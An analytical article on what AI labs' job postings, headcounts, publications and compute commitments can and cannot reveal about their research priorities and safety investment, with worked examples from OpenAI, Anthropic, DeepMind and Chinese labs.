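# Reading AI lab job postings as evidence of research priorities and safety investment

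## How a job posting comes about and what it can measure

The companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish many job postings but little about their plans. A lab can keep its next model and the size of its safety team secret, but to recruit a specialist in cyberattacks, it has to tell strangers that it wants one and roughly what the person will do. So outsiders read careers pages for signs of what a lab intends to build and how seriously it takes safety. Some count postings, as the research group Epoch AI did in March 2026, and others read single postings closely. Curated job boards sort postings for people who want to work on AI safety.

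An open role is a posting that is live on the careers page on the day of the count. Headcount is the number of people a company or team employs now. A safety role is a job meant to reduce harm from AI. That definition is loose, so anyone who counts safety roles has to say whether the count includes misuse prevention, security and policy, or only alignment research, which is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Go-to-market roles are jobs in selling a product or helping customers adopt it, and some are engineering jobs. Safety investment is the staff, money and computing power a company devotes to safety. Postings are direct evidence only of planned staff. A lab could double the computing budget of its alignment researchers without advertising a job.

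Investors used job postings as evidence well before AI watchers did, and for much the same reason. The accounting professor Alex Nekrasov told Maxey (2020), in *Savvy Investors Look to Job Postings to Predict a Company's Performance*, that companies disclose plenty about the property and equipment they buy, but need to disclose nothing about hiring except how many people they employ at year's end. Postings come from the personnel department, outside the channel through which a company manages what investors hear. In a passage that appears in IR Magazine's *Do investors look at job postings?*, Nekrasov and three co-authors argue that postings therefore weaken a company's control over how much outsiders learn, and when.

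### From approved budget to deleted page

Anthropic's *Senior Safeguards Policy Lead, Cyber Harms* (2026) is a typical posting. The job, in Washington, D.C., is to govern who gets access to the company's most sensitive cyber-related model capabilities. Anthropic's careers page runs on Greenhouse, recruiting software that keeps a public record of each posting with the same set of fields.

A job posting typically starts when a manager files a requisition, an internal request to hire, and someone with authority over the budget approves it. The only trace of this in the public record is a requisition number, 267042. The record has no field for the approval date, the number of people the lab means to hire, or whether the new person will add to the team or replace somebody who left. If the manager fills the position by moving a colleague from another team, the job may never appear on the careers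 page. A lab could move twenty engineers into safety work this way without changing an outsider's count of postings.

The company then advertises the job. The record for the Washington job gives the title, a department ("Safeguards (Trust & Safety)") and a salary of $285,000 to $330,000. Anthropic first published the posting late in the evening of August 20, 2026 and updated it almost exactly a day later. What changed is unknown. The deadline field is empty, so the posting has no set closing date. The record also has two identifiers, one for the public post and one for the internal job behind it, because a single job in Greenhouse can have several posts, such as one per city.

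Those duplicates can distort counts. LMI Institute's *Understanding How to Use Job Postings Better in Predicting Hiring Activity* describes how the economist Marissa Hashizume compared 11.5 million expired US postings with survey data on workers who changed jobs in 2025. For most of 22 broad occupational groups, the share of postings was within two percentage points of the share of job changes. But computing jobs made up 7% of postings and only 4% of job changes, apparently in large part because employers advertise one software job in many places. Construction made up 2% of postings and 6% of job changes, because builders often hire informally. So the mix of postings follows the mix of hiring fairly well unless employers recruit differently for different kinds of work, as they may well do for alignment research and enterprise sales.

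Labs also hire without using a job posting, through employee referrals, direct approaches by recruiters, and acquisitions of start-ups, which can bring in a whole staff at once. One posting can also lead to several hires from the same pool of applicants. Work Shift's *Job Postings Aren't Jobs* adds that some postings are for jobs the employer has already chosen someone to fill.

A careers page can miss a lot of hiring, because employers make some hires without a vacancy. Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger (2013), in *The Establishment-Level Behavior of Vacancies and Hiring*, used a US government survey of about 16,000 workplaces a month and found that 42% of hires happened at workplaces that had reported no vacancy at the end of the previous month. As they point out, this includes hires for vacancies that employers opened and filled between two monthly counts, so Work Shift goes too far in taking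 the figure as a sign that hiring depends heavily on channels other than postings. In a 2009 version of the paper with the same title, they estimated that more than one in six hires involved no vacancy at all, as the survey defines one.

Finally, the lab takes the posting down or leaves it up. One interviewee told SHRM, the US association of personnel managers, that outdated listings were probably a main source of apparently fake jobs, because an advertisement runs for a set time and nobody bothers to delete it once the job is filled. Even when a lab removes a posting promptly, it may have either hired someone or cut the budget. FirstIn, a service that archives company job boards, counts both outcomes together as "Filled or pulled" on its page *OpenAI hiring trends*.

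### The arithmetic of a snapshot

Most counts of postings tally what is on a lab's careers page on a given day, so they depend on how often the lab posts jobs and how long each posting stays up.

open roles = postings opened per year × average years each stays open

By Little's law, the average number of open postings equals the number opened per year multiplied by the average time each stays open, in years. This holds for averages over a period of fairly steady hiring. Suppose a lab's safety and sales teams each open ten postings a year, and each posting produces one hire. Good alignment researchers are scarce, so safety postings stay open for six months, while sales postings close in about six weeks (an eighth of a year). On an average day, the careers page then lists 10 × 0.5 = 5 safety roles and 10 × 0.125 = 1.25 sales roles. An observer would conclude that the lab is putting four times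 as much recruiting into safety as into sales, even though both teams are hiring at the same rate.

The safety team could replace its ten postings with one evergreen posting, which stays up for months or years to collect applicants continuously, and make all ten hires from it.

| Team | Postings | Open roles on an average day | Hires per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, one posting per hire | 10 a year, each open 0.5 year | 5 | 10 |
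| Sales, one posting per hire | 10 a year, each open 0.125 year | 1.25 | 10 |
| Safety, one evergreen posting | 1, always open | 1 | 10 |

The safety count has dropped from 5 to 1, and nothing about the lab's investment in safety has changed.

Five roles open on a given day could come from ten postings a year that each stay up for six months, or about forty that each stay up for six weeks. Someone who saves the careers page every day can measure how long postings stay up and use the formula to work out how many are opened per year. Estimating hires from postings requires other evidence, such as headcounts.

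### What postings predicted at ordinary companies

Postings still carry information, and the best evidence comes from companies unrelated to AI. Gutierrez, Lourie and colleagues (2019), in *Are Online Job Postings Informative to Investors?*, tested whether changes in a company's number of postings precede changes in its performance. Their sample, as Maxey describes it, covered 2,255 public companies from August 2007 to December 2016, using listings the job-search engine LinkUp collected from employers' own websites. According to the passage quoted in LinkUp's *The Market Reaction to Job Listing Data*, a rise in postings was associated with faster growth in employees, overhead costs, sales and earnings over the following year. The effect on revenue was larger than the effect on costs. Share prices also tended to rise in the two trading days around an increase, which suggests that the postings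 gave some investors new information.

Lev and Wu (2022) estimated the size of such effects in *Identifying Overvalued Stocks with Corporate Job Postings*. They counted each company's new postings in a year, excluding repeats, and divided by the company's assets, for 17,780 company-years. A posting rate one standard deviation higher was associated with sales growth the next year that was 22% above the sample average of 11.3%, or about two and a half percentage points higher. Once postings were in the model, research spending and capital spending did not significantly predict sales. The link between postings and sales growth was stronger at companies whose postings asked for more education or experience, a group that would surely include AI labs.

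Gutierrez and colleagues found the link stronger when postings probably represented growth rather than replacement. This makes sense because a company that adds a position expects to have work for it. A company that replaces a departed employee ends up with the same headcount, so the posting shows only that someone left. This makes safety postings hard to interpret. If half of an alignment team resigned and the lab tried to replace them, its careers page would fill up with alignment postings, just as it would if the lab were expanding the team.

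These findings carry over to AI labs only in part. Both samples consist of listed companies and end by 2017, before Anthropic existed. The more important limit is what the researchers measured. Gutierrez and colleagues followed changes in a company's own count, and Lev and Wu counted new postings over a whole year. Neither team took one day's open roles, split them into categories and inferred priorities from the proportions. The research therefore supports inferring that a lab advertising far more than last year probably expects to grow. It gives much less support to inferring that a lab with 5 safety roles and 50 sales roles cares ten times as much about sales.

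### Ghost jobs

A ghost job is a posting that the employer does not currently intend to fill. If ghost jobs are common, a careers page overstates even planned hiring.

The most repeated academic estimate of ghost jobs comes from Ng (2024), *Why is it so hard to find a job now?* Ng collected 269,347 English-language Glassdoor reviews in which job seekers described their interviews. ChatGPT-4o labeled 2,000 of them by whether they indicated a ghost job, and Ng trained a smaller language model on those labels to classify the rest. This method gave an estimate of 21%, while a search for telltale keywords in the same reviews gave 1.6%.

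The two methods' estimates differ thirteenfold, which is a reason to doubt both. Ng prefers the higher figure, 21%, partly because it is closer to a statistic from Lisa Simon, chief economist of the jobs analytics firm Revelio Labs, that one in two postings in 2024 did not result in a hire. But Ng had no set of known ghost jobs to check against. The model also flagged 74.8% of all reviews with a negative rating. Ng treats this as a sign that the classifier works, but it could equally mean that the classifier detects annoyed applicants, some of whom lost to a better candidate. Ng's definition also includes postings that an employer keeps up to maintain a pipeline of talent, so some evergreen postings would count as ghost jobs. The figure is best read as "up to 21%", which is how Ng words it.

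Most newer figures are less reliable. In *The Ghost Job Economy*, MyPerfectResume subtracted 5.2 million hires from the 7.4 million openings that US employers reported for June 2025 and concluded that 30% of openings never led to a hire. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Arizona senator warns ‘ghost jobs’ are warping labor data*, repeats the calculation for April 2026, with 7.6 million openings and 5.1 million hires, and gets roughly one in three. But employers count openings on the last business day of the month and hires over the whole month, so a job open on April 30 may be filled in May. Davis and colleagues found that between 2001 and 2006 employers made 1.3 hires a month for every vacancy open at the end of the previous month, so the same subtraction would have given a negative number of ghost jobs.

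A posting's age is also a poor test of whether an employer means to fill it. Clarify Capital's *Ghost Jobs Are Haunting the U.S. Job Market* examined 176,268 listings on the job site Indeed in February 2026 and flagged every one that had been up for 30 days or more. That rule would eventually flag every posting from the two teams in the example above, even though all of them led to a hire.

The most useful recent figure is probably from Greenhouse, which can see both postings and hires. According to JobMentis' *Ghost jobs*, Greenhouse reported in 2025 that employers never fill 18 to 22% of the postings in a given quarter. That is similar to Ng's figure but measures something else, since an employer can fully intend to hire and then lose the budget or find nobody suitable. None of these estimates is specific to AI labs.

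### Postings that stay open for years

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI had 749 open roles, and FirstIn listed the ten that had been open longest. "Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training" was first, at 3.2 years, and "Researcher, Alignment" had been open for 2.0 years. FirstIn says roles stay open this long because "the bar is high, the pay is off, or nobody is saying yes". If that is right, OpenAI has spent years failing to fill two central safety jobs.

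The rest of the list makes this hard to believe. It includes a plain "Data Engineer" (2.9 years), "Software Engineer, Data Acquisition" (also 2.9) and "Software Engineer, Data Infrastructure" (2.1). It is not plausible that one of the best-known employers in technology has looked for a data engineer since 2023 without finding one. Broad titles like these suit an evergreen posting, through which a team takes on good people whenever they turn up. The simplest account is that the two research postings work the same way. (The list also has an application security job and one called "Integrity Foundations", so the number of safety roles in it is two, three or four depending on the definition.)

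This is an inference from titles and dates, and the two readings can both be true, because a team with a very high bar that hires anyone who clears it would never take its posting down. A posting with an old opening date may also describe a newer job, since a recruiter can rewrite the text under the same record. Evidence of hires, such as public profiles of people who joined OpenAI in those positions after the postings went up, would separate the readings. If a dozen people joined through the safety-training posting, it has been a steady source of staff. If nobody did, OpenAI has either spent three years looking for a safety researcher without hiring one, or stopped looking and left the page up. In a snapshot, the posting counts as one open role out of 749 in all of these cases.

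## Counting open roles and estimating safety investment

Counting a lab's open roles takes little more than a script. The observer downloads every posting on the careers page, assigns each to a category such as sales, research or safety, and divides the number in each category by the total. Repeating the count a year later, or for another lab, allows a comparison. Nearly all the judgment is in defining the categories. A lab may want one lawyer to negotiate data-center contracts and another to work on AI regulation, and whoever defines the categories decides whether either job counts as a safety role.

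### Epoch AI's count

Epoch AI's March 2026 count is probably the most informative so far, because it covers two dates. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) collected open roles early that month at labs including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. For Anthropic and OpenAI, they also compared the shares of open roles with those from a year earlier.

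| Share of open roles | Anthropic, a year earlier | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, a year earlier | OpenAI, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go-to-market | 17% | 31% | 18% | 28% |
| Adoption roles (part of go-to-market) | 5% | 11% | 11% | 17% |
| Go-to-market without adoption roles (by subtraction) | 12% | 20% | 7% | 11% |
| Research | not given | 12% | not given | 7% |

Adoption roles are technical jobs, such as solutions architect and forward deployed engineer, that help customers fit the lab's AI products into their business. Someone could reasonably count these as engineering jobs instead, which would lower OpenAI's go-to-market share from 28% to 11%. Even then, go-to-market would be larger than research at both labs.

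The rise over the year is better evidence than the gap between sales and research postings on one day. If sales postings close faster than research postings, the difference distorts both years' counts in about the same way, so much of the error cancels when an observer compares a lab with its own past. Comparisons of this kind also predicted growth at ordinary companies.

The study is less informative about research because it has no earlier research share for comparison. Even with one, a falling share could hide growth. If a lab went from 40 research postings out of 200 to 60 out of 500, its research share would drop from 20% to 12%, even though it was advertising 50% more research jobs. Absolute numbers help here, and OpenAI's can be roughly estimated. Denain and Hutcheson counted 21 roles related to its chip effort and put them at 3% of the total, which implies about 700 open roles. Research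 at 7% would then be around 50 postings.

The main caveats, which Denain and Hutcheson acknowledge, are that postings do not show how big a team already is or how many people the lab will hire from each posting.

Comparing labs is also difficult because they divide up their work differently. DeepMind's postings reveal little about sales because Google's existing sales organization distributes its Gemini models. xAI had 27 open roles in human data, which involves labeling and producing training material. The other labs also depend on this work but tend to outsource it or recruit for it less visibly. A lab's share of open roles in sales or human data can therefore understate how much it cares about revenue or relies on human labelers.

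### A second count and its categories

*Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, an independent count in a newsletter, found that go-to-market jobs made up about 40% of open roles at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The writer had Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, go through the careers pages of those two labs and DeepMind. The count probably dates from the end of 2025, because the writer did it "over the holiday" and describes research the labs published that year, and because the 708 postings at all three labs are about as many as OpenAI alone had by March.

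If both counts used the same categories, go-to-market's share would have had to peak around New Year and then fall by a quarter within a few months at both companies. That is hard to reconcile with the steep rise Denain and Hutcheson found over the full year. It is more likely that the two counts defined the category differently. The newsletter's go-to-market category explicitly includes marketing and partnerships, while Denain and Hutcheson describe theirs as sales and sales-related roles and mention neither.

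About 80 of 700 postings would have to change category to raise OpenAI's share from 28% to 40%. Marketing and partnerships might account for that many, but neither article breaks down its figures in enough detail to check. *What frontier AI labs are actually building* (2026), an unofficial tracker that scraped 3,156 postings from 25 companies in May 2026, got results close to Epoch AI's. It put go-to-market roles at 29% of postings for OpenAI, and its counts imply about 30% for Anthropic.

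Narrow categories can mislead even more. OpenAI had 25 postings for forward deployed engineers and Anthropic had 2. The newsletter writer inferred from this 12.5-fold difference in a single job title that the two companies sell in quite different ways. With the broader adoption category, the difference shrinks to 17% of open roles against 11%.

The two counts also differ on research at OpenAI. The 708-role count includes only seven research postings there, while Epoch AI's share implies about 50. The writer suggested that OpenAI's research teams were full, that it was hiring through private channels, or that "the research phase is over and it's time to ship", and thought its 31 openings for product engineers pointed to the last. The count may also have missed some research jobs, because the writer categorized postings by department, and a research job in a department whose name didn't suggest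 research could easily have been put in another category.

This affects the newsletter's most striking claim, that OpenAI's alignment team "exists but isn't publicly hiring" and that the company's safety hiring was all traditional security. Listings from the time contradict it. OpenAI published *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2025) under "Safety Systems" on July 26, 2025, with a salary of $380,000 to $460,000, and the posting was still on an investor's job board on December 19. An outside job board can lag behind the employer's own page, so this is not conclusive evidence that the role was still open. But OpenAI's "Researcher, Alignment" posting had been open for two years by August 2026, so it was probably live throughout the period.

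The claim therefore looks wrong, at least as a statement about public postings. It would be fair to say that OpenAI advertised few alignment jobs. They were easy to overlook because the newsletter put alignment under research and grouped the rest of AI safety with trust and safety and security engineering. Even a correctly classified alignment job could be left out of the safety figures.

### One lab, three safety shares

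The May 2026 tracker shows how much the result can depend on the definition of a safety role. Anthropic had 18 postings in safety and alignment, 48 in trust and safety (mainly preventing misuse of its models), and 25 in legal and compliance. The tracker gives their total as 91, or 21% of the company's openings, which implies about 433 openings overall.

| Definition of a safety role | Open roles | Share of the lab's total |
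|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, safety and alignment only | 18 | 4% |
| Anthropic, adding trust and safety | 66 | 15% |
| Anthropic, adding legal and compliance as well | 91 | 21% |
| DeepMind, safety and alignment only | 6 | 9% |

All three Anthropic shares come from the same careers-page postings. The 21% figure is hard to defend as a measure of safety because companies hire lawyers for many reasons. In March, for example, Denain and Hutcheson found three open legal roles at Anthropic for negotiating data-center and similar contracts. The choice between 4% and 15% depends on the observer's concern. The 18 roles are the better count for judging whether Anthropic is preparing for models that pursue aims of their own, but an observer worried about terrorists using today's models would also include the 48.

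The tracker treats all 91 roles as a "compliance cluster" needed to sell to large companies and governments. It similarly attributes OpenAI's 58 trust and safety roles to government contracts and "not mission". Both explanations could be right, but the counts are not evidence for either, because a company hiring an analyst to block bioweapons requests would advertise the same job whether it was worried about bioweapons or about losing a customer.

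On the same narrow definition, safety roles make up 9% of DeepMind's postings and 4% of Anthropic's, although DeepMind had only a third as many safety postings. Part of the difference comes from go-to-market roles, which were one of DeepMind's 67 or so openings but a much larger share of Anthropic's. Excluding them at both labs raises Anthropic's share to 6% (18 of 303) and leaves DeepMind's at 9% (6 of 66). The remaining gap depends on so few postings that it would be a mistake to rank the two labs on these figures. If DeepMind had filled two of its six safety roles the day before the scrape, its share would also have been about 6%.

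### Estimates of safety staff

Headcount is closer than open roles to what most people mean by safety investment. The best-known estimate comes from Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), which offers "a rough estimate" of staffing and concludes that investment in safety roles looks like a rounding error beside the money going into more powerful systems. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, reports that about 373 of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work full-time on safety, or 3.4%.

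According to Mentat, the counting method is undisclosed and "safety" is undefined. That makes the 3.4% figure difficult to use, because it could be a fair count of alignment researchers or a serious undercount of everyone working to reduce harm. The average also hides big differences between labs. Mentat puts OpenAI at roughly 200 safety staff and xAI at two or three. Even a perfect headcount would not quite support Olson's conclusion about investment, because it would measure staff rather than spending.

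Anthropic's statement suggests that Olson used a fairly narrow definition of safety staff. In July 2026, according to Axios' *Help wanted*, Anthropic had 32 openings for people to prevent misuse of its models and said it employed hundreds of people dedicated to safety. Subtracting OpenAI's 200 and xAI's two or three from Olson's total leaves about 170 people for Anthropic and DeepMind together, but "hundreds" at Anthropic alone must mean at least 200. Anthropic's safety staff may have grown quickly between March and July, but the company was probably also counting people whom Olson left out, such as the analysts who look for misuse.

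To turn "hundreds" into a share, an outsider needs Anthropic's total headcount, and the company's preparations to sell shares to the public have made that possible. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, reports from an updated prospectus that average compensation in the third quarter of 2026 was $106,920 per employee per month. Dividing the quarterly bill by three months of average pay gives the number of employees:

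$1.7 billion ÷ (3 × $106,920) ≈ 5,300

A second figure roughly agrees. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, gives revenue of $6.6 million per employee over twelve months. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone was $33.24 billion, which implies about 5,000 employees, and including the last quarter of 2025 would raise that estimate somewhat.

In a company of 5,300 employees, 200 safety staff would be 4% and 900 would be 17%. Anthropic's statement is compatible with either, so it leaves almost as wide a range as the three definitions of a safety posting. A safety headcount from Anthropic, with a definition of who is included, would be more useful than all of these estimates.

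The pay and revenue figures cover the whole company and do not separate out safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to register its shares for sale, says that as a public benefit corporation, Anthropic is legally required to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. That duty doesn't set a minimum number of safety researchers. An investor document may also be a poor source on safety spending. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic is playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wants to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

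Job titles make it hard for outsiders to estimate safety investment more accurately. Dunham (2026), in *AI labs are giving everyone the same title. Does seniority still matter?*, reports Revelio Labs data showing that 30% of staff at OpenAI, 33% at Anthropic and 75% at Thinking Machines Lab, a newer company, have the title "member of technical staff". The title doesn't show what someone works on, and the AI labs don't add a word like "senior" or "principal", as older technology firms such as Oracle usually do. Caelan Wilkie-Rogers, an economic analyst at Revelio, told Dunham that the labs want their researchers to do engineering and their engineers to do research, and suggested that a vague title might also help hide people's work from rival recruiters.

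This problem is manageable for postings, because a careful counter can read the description that follows the title, but a professional profile may contain only the title. At Anthropic, a third of 5,300 is about 1,750 people. If one in ten of them worked on safety, a count based on titles would miss 175 safety staff, as many as Olson's total leaves for Anthropic and DeepMind combined.

### Counting publications

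Another approach is to count the research that labs publish. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected the titles and dates of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts, and 233 papers in DeepMind's publications index. Finke used Google's Gemini model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else, then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a trend over time for each company.

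The safety share of Anthropic's publications fell clearly over time, while OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's rose slightly. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its output around 2023, and that someone judging only by current publications might rate it equal to OpenAI. The companies' confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, and Finke warned that it was doubtful how well the measure captured what it was supposed to.

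One reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment site, which Finke's script had not covered. This alone could explain the decline if Anthropic moved more of its safety writing there over time. Finke accepted the point and said a second version would probably be needed.

Another reader raised the deeper objection that the share of publications about safety depends heavily on what each lab keeps secret. Labs publish little of the research that makes their most advanced models more capable, but they do publish safety work, and DeepMind also publishes a great deal of science unrelated to language models. If a lab stopped publishing capabilities research, its safety share would rise sharply even if none of its researchers changed what they worked on. Finke asked whether better filtering of public data could fix this. The reader thought not, and that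 seems right, because calculating the share requires knowing the total amount of research, which is not public. A publication count can still show that a lab does some safety research and on what topics.

### Computing power

Safety research also needs computing power, which costs a large lab more than staff. Fried reports that Anthropic has computing commitments of $637 billion. Its payments to one supplier, SpaceX, could reach $3.1 billion a month, nearly twice what Kabir reports it paid all its employees in a quarter. How a lab divides its computing power between capabilities and safety may matter more than how many people it hires for either, and a careers page has almost no information about that division.

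In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to Superalignment, a new team that was to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. By May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded it. Half a dozen people familiar with the team then told Fortune (2024) that its total computing budget had never come close to 20%, yet OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for the chips used to train and run models.

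The promise was also too vague for people inside the company to check easily. According to Quartz, one of Fortune's sources said OpenAI had never made clear whether it meant 20% each year for four years or 5% a year for four years. If OpenAI's computing power had stayed constant, the first reading would have given the team four times as much as the second. An outsider counting safety postings in 2023 could not have known which one OpenAI intended, or that its leadership was refusing the team's requests.

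## Reading the wording of individual postings

A count treats every posting as one unit. The wording contains far more information, but it supports some conclusions much better than others. If a company advertises for someone to speed up its software on Nvidia chips, it almost certainly uses Nvidia chips. If it advertises for a researcher on a new safety team, it wants to staff that team, though it may fail to. Inferring from either posting what the company's leaders believe, or what they will keep funding, takes much more guesswork.

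### Tools and tasks

Chinese AI companies make a good test because outsiders are eager to know which chips they use. The US government restricts sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) looked for answers in postings from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba.

ByteDance was advertising for an "Inference GPU Performance Optimization Expert". The person hired would use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, to speed up ByteDance's main inference software, which runs finished models to answer users' requests. ByteDance also asked for TensorRT-LLM, a software library optimized for Nvidia chips. Wu and colleagues call this a "smoking gun" that ByteDance runs Nvidia chips, and that seems right. ByteDance would have no reason to pay an expert to tune software for chips it doesn't run, and a false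 description would attract the wrong applicants.

In another posting, ByteDance gives priority to people who know Ascend or Cambricon chips, which are Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's. This is weaker evidence because it describes a preferred applicant, not the work. ByteDance could be running thousands of these chips, or it could want someone to advise on whether to buy any. Wu and colleagues conclude only that the company is looking into other kinds of chips.

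Z.ai boasted in one posting that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on domestic chips. But GLM-Image has 16 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues think Z.ai's largest models are probably 10 to 100 times bigger. Their best guess is that Chinese labs often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for the main training of large models. The postings alone can't establish this, because none gives the number of each kind of chip.

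The study also found nothing about Chinese companies renting computing power abroad, a known gap in US export controls. This is only weak evidence that they don't, because a company that relied on the gap would have good reason to keep it out of an advertisement. Wu or Anthropic's Claude model did all the translating, according to Epoch AI, but this is less of a worry than it might seem because product names like CUDA come through intact.

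Postings about data centers can reflect existing facilities or planned ones. DeepSeek advertised a job in data-center operations in Inner Mongolia, so it probably had a site there or expected one soon. MiniMax wanted people to help build its own data centers, which could be years from opening.

### Two safety postings at OpenAI

OpenAI advertised for a researcher on misalignment, the failure that alignment research tries to prevent. In a copy of the posting dated April 29, 2026, the company wrote that it was "building" a team for this within its Safety Systems department. The researcher would create demonstrations of how AI could go badly wrong, turn them into repeatable tests, stress-test whole products automatically, and study why safeguards fail. The pay was $295,000 to $445,000.

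We can safely infer that OpenAI wanted at least one more senior person on this work. The state of the team is harder to judge. OpenAI had advertised a job with the same title in July 2025, so it had been recruiting for at least nine months, yet it still described the team as under construction. The team may have been growing slowly, or nobody may have updated the description. The bottom of the salary range had also dropped by $85,000 since July. That could mean OpenAI considered the work less important or would now accept less experienced people, although it still asked for a senior researcher with at least four years in the field.

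OpenAI's undated posting for a *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* concerns AI that speeds up the development of better AI. The job is on the Preparedness team, which deals with the most severe risks from new models, and pays $380,000 to $500,000 in San Francisco or London. OpenAI lists seven focus areas, including overseeing models that surpass human abilities, searching automatically for serious misbehavior, tracking how close AI is to replacing OpenAI's own technical staff, and prototyping ways to verify that parties comply with future AI safety agreements.

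Seven areas are far too many for one researcher, and OpenAI calls them a subset, so the list is best read as options for a new hire to choose from. The posting is therefore good evidence that Preparedness wants people to work on self-improving AI, but poor evidence that anyone at OpenAI is working on verifying agreements. A paper or a named project lead would show that someone is. OpenAI also writes that faster AI development "may culminate" in recursive self-improvement, but it gives no date, and the posting shouldn't be read as a forecast.

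### Five versions of a DeepMind posting

When a company rewrites a job posting, the changes can look like evidence that its priorities have changed. Google DeepMind has advertised at least five times for a scientist to study what comes after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most cognitive tasks.

Google DeepMind took down the first known version of its *Research Scientist, Post-AGI Research* posting in April 2025. The next version, taken down in October, omitted machine consciousness but was otherwise almost unchanged. Google DeepMind then rewrote the job around society and politics for a version with a December deadline. The version posted on March 3, 2026 was technical, and its deadline was apparently extended from March 17 to March 23. *Research Scientist, Social Sciences, Post-AGI Research* (2026) followed in June.

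| Known dates | Main subjects | PhD fields |
|---|---|---|
| Removed April 25, 2025 | The path from AGI to superintelligence, machine consciousness, effects on society | Computer science, mathematics, social sciences, philosophy |
| Removed October 2, 2025 | The same, without machine consciousness | The same |
| Deadline December 15, 2025 | Political, economic, social and cultural effects | Mostly social sciences, with law, philosophy and computer science |
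| Posted March 3, 2026, deadline March 23 | Technical paths after AGI, scaling laws, forecasting | Computer science, mathematics, physics, cybernetics, neuroscience |
| Posted June 18, 2026 | Political, economic, social and cultural effects | Nearly the same as for December |

(Scaling laws are formulas that relate an AI system's performance to the resources that go into it.)

Most of the December text returned in DeepMind's June posting, and the March posting had mentioned "our interdisciplinary post-AGI research team" as a group the new person would work with. Someone who stopped reading in March might have concluded that DeepMind had lost interest in consciousness, turned to politics, then given up on society altogether and settled on forecasting. The simpler explanation is that one team advertised a very broad job in early 2025 and narrower ones later, with the social questions in the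 December and June postings and the questions about superhuman AI in the March one.

Two versions open at the same time would be stronger evidence of separate vacancies. None of the known dates overlap, but the opening dates of the first three versions are missing, so an overlap is possible.

Machine consciousness fits this explanation less well. DeepMind deleted it from all three places where it had appeared, which looks deliberate, and it is absent from every later version. DeepMind may have hired a consciousness researcher in the first round and not needed another, or it may have dropped the subject. It may also have disliked the publicity, since 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a 'Post-AGI' Research Scientist* had featured machine consciousness prominently. The wording fits all three explanations, though new staff or papers on consciousness would favor the first.

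### What leaders believe

404 Media suggested that the DeepMind posting showed companies taking "concrete steps" toward life after AGI, or at least continuing to signal that they think AGI is achievable. The second possibility matters because a posting is public and costs almost nothing to publish, so a company can use one to look serious about the future whether or not it is.

In July 2026, Axios presented Anthropic's 32 openings for preventing misuse as a guide to how AI could end civilization, and as proof that the company was putting money behind its belief in the dangers. One opening was for an "Enforcement Analyst" for radiological and nuclear harms. Anthropic's spokesperson gave a more mundane explanation for the alarming titles. The spokesperson said the company names the exact harm to recruit the right candidates, and that it regularly hires experts in sensitive fields to test its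 models before release.

The spokesperson has an obvious interest in making the jobs sound routine, but the explanation convincingly accounts for the wording. A nuclear engineer searching for work is unlikely to click on "Trust and Safety Analyst". Similar titles had appeared earlier. In January, *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?* (Konrad, 2026) described an Anthropic posting for a "Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives". By July, OpenAI was recruiting a researcher on biological and chemical risks at $295,000 to $445,000. Jobs like these are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders are unusually afraid of their own technology.

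The argument about money is even weaker, because the sum is too small to be much evidence of deep conviction. Axios reports pay in the middle to upper $200,000s. At $275,000 each, 32 analysts would cost about $9 million a year in salary, or roughly half a percent of what Anthropic paid its whole staff in the third quarter of 2026.

Leaders' own statements are better evidence of what they think, or at least of what they want people to believe they think. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, at $555,000 plus equity, its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly explained why. *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he named cybersecurity, biological capabilities and the safety of systems that can improve themselves. OpenAI was at least partly filling an old position, although the high salary makes the job look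 like a new commitment. It already had a preparedness team, and in 2024 it had moved the previous head, Aleksander Madry, to a job centered on AI reasoning.

### Security jobs

Labs also advertise for people to stop spies and insiders from stealing their secrets. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) repeats counts of this recruitment that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs. Anthropic's count rose from 9 in 2024 to 14 in 2025 and 33 by mid-November 2026. OpenAI's rose from 9 in 2025 to 22 in 2026.

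It is unclear whether Revelio's figures count employees or job postings. Ma writes that Anthropic has hired 33 employees. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese article on the same figures, uses a word for recruitment that could cover unfilled jobs. (Its summary dates Anthropic's figure of 9 to 2023, but the body of the article agrees with Ma on 2024.) The figures may be more likely to count postings, since they come with salary ranges, which are typical of postings. Either way, both companies' numbers more than doubled in under a year, though some increase was to be expected because both were growing fast.

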